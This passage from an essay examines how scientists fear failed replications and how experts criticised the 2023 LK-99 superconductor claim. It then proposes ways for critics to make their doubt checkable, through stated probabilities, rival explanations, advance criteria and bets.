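The changes are measured in standard deviations. Smaller samples of students and psychology researchers gave similar answers, although the researchers were more forgiving of a scientist who simply moved on.

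Scientists seem to fear a failed replication more than they need to. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 published scientists, recruited mostly through psychology networks. Some imagined that another laboratory had failed to replicate one of their own findings, and others imagined this happening to another scientist. On a scale from 1 (little damage to a reputation) to 5 (a lot), the first group rated the damage to themselves at 2.87, while the second rated the damage to the other scientist at 2.24. That second rating was 2.09 when the other scientist admitted the error and 2.38 when the scientist still defended the finding.

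The fear has some basis. Mede et al. cite a 2020 experiment in which people who learned of a failed replication found the original authors less trustworthy. The two surveys also used invented scenarios with nothing at stake, whereas a real team that admits a mistake could lose a company, a patent or twenty years of work.

Both surveys measured the reputation of the scientist who made the original claim, but not that of the people who ran the replication, which Ebersole and colleagues list as a subject for future work. Fetterman said in Science News' *In science, a lack of replication shouldn’t kill your reputation* that nobody should be "demonized" for trying to correct an error, but that is a view about how people should behave. A critic who admits a mistake would probably also gain respect, since people were rewarding openness to evidence, though the surveys only suggest this.

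### What experts said about LK-99 in the first days

The remark about LK-99 that sounds most contemptuous came from Michael Norman, a theorist at Argonne National Laboratory, who told *Science* that the Korean scientists "look like real amateurs" because of how they had presented their findings. In *reports of unidentified superconducting objects*, Keith pairs this remark with a technical explanation Norman suggested to *Chemistry World*. Copper filaments or inclusions scattered through an insulating, diamagnetic material, he said, could fool a team into thinking it had a superconductor.

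This was a good guess. Pure copper-doped lead apatite turned out to be a diamagnetic insulator, and the Southeast University group later found islands of copper in its sample. Norman missed the main cause, copper sulphide, but he was right that a second substance could produce the signs of superconductivity. In Live Science's *Did scientists really create a room temperature superconductor?* he also said he wanted evidence of zero resistance and the Meissner effect, "preferably in a single phase sample", meaning one without a second substance mixed in. His laboratory was trying to make the material at the time.

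The word "amateurs" added almost nothing to this. A careless paper is a little more likely to contain a careless measurement, but people also write carelessly when they are in a hurry to announce something real. A physicist from another field, writing in Big Think, noticed the same imprecise language and poor images, blamed the rush to publish, and still judged the evidence "substantial". Both criticized the presentation, but Norman reached the better conclusion because he knew how a mixture of metal and insulator can behave.

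Pablo Esquinazi, who headed a division for magnetism and superconductivity at the University of Leipzig, was just as blunt, telling Vice that the electrical measurements "cannot be taken seriously in the way they presented". He was right, but the quoted remark does not identify the fault, so readers could not have checked it. Nadya Mason gave them something to look for when she objected that the graphs of the same measurements had too coarse a scale to distinguish zero resistance from a small resistance.

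Esquinazi was more specific about the video, saying that a sample with a magnetically ordered part could behave the same way on or near a magnet. He passed on a video from Jorge Hirsch that demonstrated this. Within about two weeks, the Peking University group had seen its own ferromagnetic flakes stand up on edge. By contrast, The Conversation offered the charitable but incorrect explanation that imperfections had left only part of the sample superconducting.

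Two materials scientists at Oxford, Susannah Speller and Chris Grovenor, made perhaps the best early statement of doubt, and they did so without insulting anyone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint on a superconductor showing levitation at room temperature*, they called the result "interesting, but not yet wholly convincing". They wrote that the sharp drop in resistivity suggested an abrupt phase transition at around 100 °C, but not necessarily a superconducting one. If much of the sample had become superconducting, they would have expected a similarly sharp change in magnetisation and an anomaly in the specific heat, and they saw neither in the data. The compound responsible was copper sulphide, which has a phase transition at 104 °C, so Speller and Grovenor had described the answer without knowing which compound was involved.

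Other early objections had little to do with whether LK-99 was a superconductor:

- Several people pointed out that no journal had reviewed the preprints. *Nature* had reviewed both of Ranga Dias's room-temperature claims, and later retracted them.
- The Spectator Australia's *Why I’m sceptical about a superconductor breakthrough* (2023) remarked on an "unknown team" and its lack of modesty. The team had certainly boasted, calling its work "a brand-new historical event that opens a new era for humankind".
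- An engineer at Glasgow told Science Media Centre that the material's critical current and mechanical properties needed improvement. This matters for cables and magnets, but a superconductor that makes poor wire is still a superconductor.

Mason was much kinder about the team than Norman. She told Live Science that rushing out a paper with a Nobel Prize at stake was "normal scientific behavior", and that she was thrilled to see people trying to repeat the work. But kind remarks need checking as much as harsh ones. Mason also reasoned that people would try this only if they found the claim promising, which does not follow, because the test is cheap enough that they might run it even on a claim they doubt.

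### When the complaint against critics is fair

Enthusiasts often say that experts protect their own territory. In New York's *I Almost Sound Like a Crazy Person*, a journalist writes that scientists can be "bull-headed" and that consensus has always owed as much to "politics and intellectual fashion" as to theory and data. The claim about consensus is exaggerated for superconductors, since physicists accepted the cuprates within months of seeing samples. But the colleagues who pushed Dan Shechtman out of his research group over quasicrystals did behave as enthusiasts describe, and Hirsch's trouble publishing his objections to Dias shows that doubters can meet resistance too.

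Doubting LK-99 because nobody had heard of the team was gatekeeping in this sense. The team's obscurity was also very weak evidence against the claim. Many earlier false claims came from established laboratories, so coming from a famous one would not have made this claim much more probable. The base rate of a few per cent already covers both well-known and obscure teams. Anyone who cuts that figure heavily because a team is obscure needs to show that obscure teams have done worse, and no one has made that comparison.

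There is some evidence that people whose job is to judge ideas undervalue new ones. Progress Focused describes a 2016 study by Justin Berg in which circus professionals predicted how audiences would receive new acts. Performers who created acts predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, though they overrated their own. The managers did no better than members of the public, and they were least accurate about the most novel acts, which they underrated.

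The result may not carry over to physics, because a circus act's success depends on whether an audience likes it, and a material's resistance does not. Still, it suggests that critics who make things themselves deserve close attention. LK-99's doubters included many such people, some of whom were trying to make the material.

Doubt can also carry no risk for the doubter. "We should wait for replication" is sensible advice, but a person can say it with equal confidence whether the claim is true or false, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. It also commits the speaker to no probability, so neither outcome can prove the speaker wrong. Harris at least committed to an answer by jokingly citing Betteridge's law, which says that the answer to any headline ending in a question mark is "no". But the law applies equally well to every other claim in the news, so a reader learns nothing from it about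 LK-99.

### Doubt that a listener can check

In late July 2023 a physicist could have put the case against LK-99 like this:

> About 25 claims like this one have failed, so I give it a 2% chance. The drop in resistance looks to me like a phase transition in some impurity. If two laboratories independently find zero resistance and a full Meissner effect in a pure sample, I'll raise that to about 90%. Until then I'll bet $200 against your $10 that it isn't a superconductor.

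A listener can hold the physicist to each sentence. No experiment described here tested a statement like this, so its effect on trust is partly a guess, but the research gives some reasons to prefer it to "I'm sceptical".

Critics can make their doubt clearer by giving a probability. "Sceptical" can mean a 1% or a 40% chance that the claim is true, and people with such different views should make very different decisions about testing it. A probability also lets others score the critic later, provided the critic forecasts enough questions. If each claim has a 2% chance of being true, it would take about 50 claims to expect one success, so the critic's record has to include less extreme questions.

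Stating the number of earlier failures first may also make doubt less jarring. Kim and Goodman found no penalty for negative reviewers when people already expected complaints. A listener who knows that 25 claims have failed should be less surprised when a physicist doubts the next one. Douglas Natelson did this gently when he told Scientific American that it is not unusual for people to see "weird stuff" that later comes to nothing.

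**Critics can state doubt well by naming a rival explanation.** Readers in Stein and Meyersohn's study wanted more evidence from people who corrected a claim, and a critic can offer a specific mechanism as evidence before anyone has run a test. Naming one also helps protect listeners from the effect Amabile found, that a harsh tone can make a critic sound clever regardless of content. Listeners can ask which fault the critic has in mind and whether anyone can look for it.

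A critic who names a rival explanation should also say how likely it is, because it may be wrong. Suppose Norman had given copper filaments a 30% chance of explaining LK-99 and had left 68% for other errors. Somebody then shows that the sample contains no filaments.

| Explanation | Before the test | After ruling out copper filaments |
|---|---|---|
| Copper filaments | 30% | 0% |
| Some other error | 68% | 97.1% |
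| A superconductor | 2% | 2.9% |

The test raised the claim's probability by less than one percentage point. If the critic had mentioned only copper, the same result would have looked like strong evidence for a superconductor.

Critics can state doubt well by saying what would change their minds. Norman did this when he asked for zero resistance and the Meissner effect in a single-phase sample. It is best done before the results arrive, since a critic who sets the standard afterwards can always ask for one more test. The standard should also match the probability the critic gives the claim. Positive results from two independent laboratories, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would raise a 2% claim to 89%, so the imaginary physicist's offer is consistent.

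The surveys of scientists' reputations give some support to naming a deciding result in advance. People respected researchers who followed up a failed replication or accepted that the original result might be wrong. If the same is true of critics, conceding should harm their reputations less than they fear. Critics can also concede more easily when they have already said which result would settle the question.

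**Accept a bet.** A bet gives the doubter something to lose. At 2%, the physicist expects to gain

0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $200 = $5.80.

Someone who gives the LK-99 claim a 40% chance of being true expects to gain $74 by betting $10 against the physicist's $200, so both should be willing to bet. The odds show how strongly the physicist doubts the claim. Accepting an even-money bet would show only that the physicist puts its chance below 50%, while staking $200 to win $10 makes sense only if the physicist puts it below about 4.8%.

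No evidence here shows that betting makes a critic more trusted, and it could make them less trusted. Some people made money from LK-99's failure, and a listener who already suspects critics of bad motives may see a bet as another bad motive. Promising the winnings to charity would reduce that problem. Many honest physicists also dislike gambling or work for employers who would object, so refusing a bet is only weak evidence of bluffing. A critic who won't bet can still write down a prediction with a number and a date, so that others can check it later.
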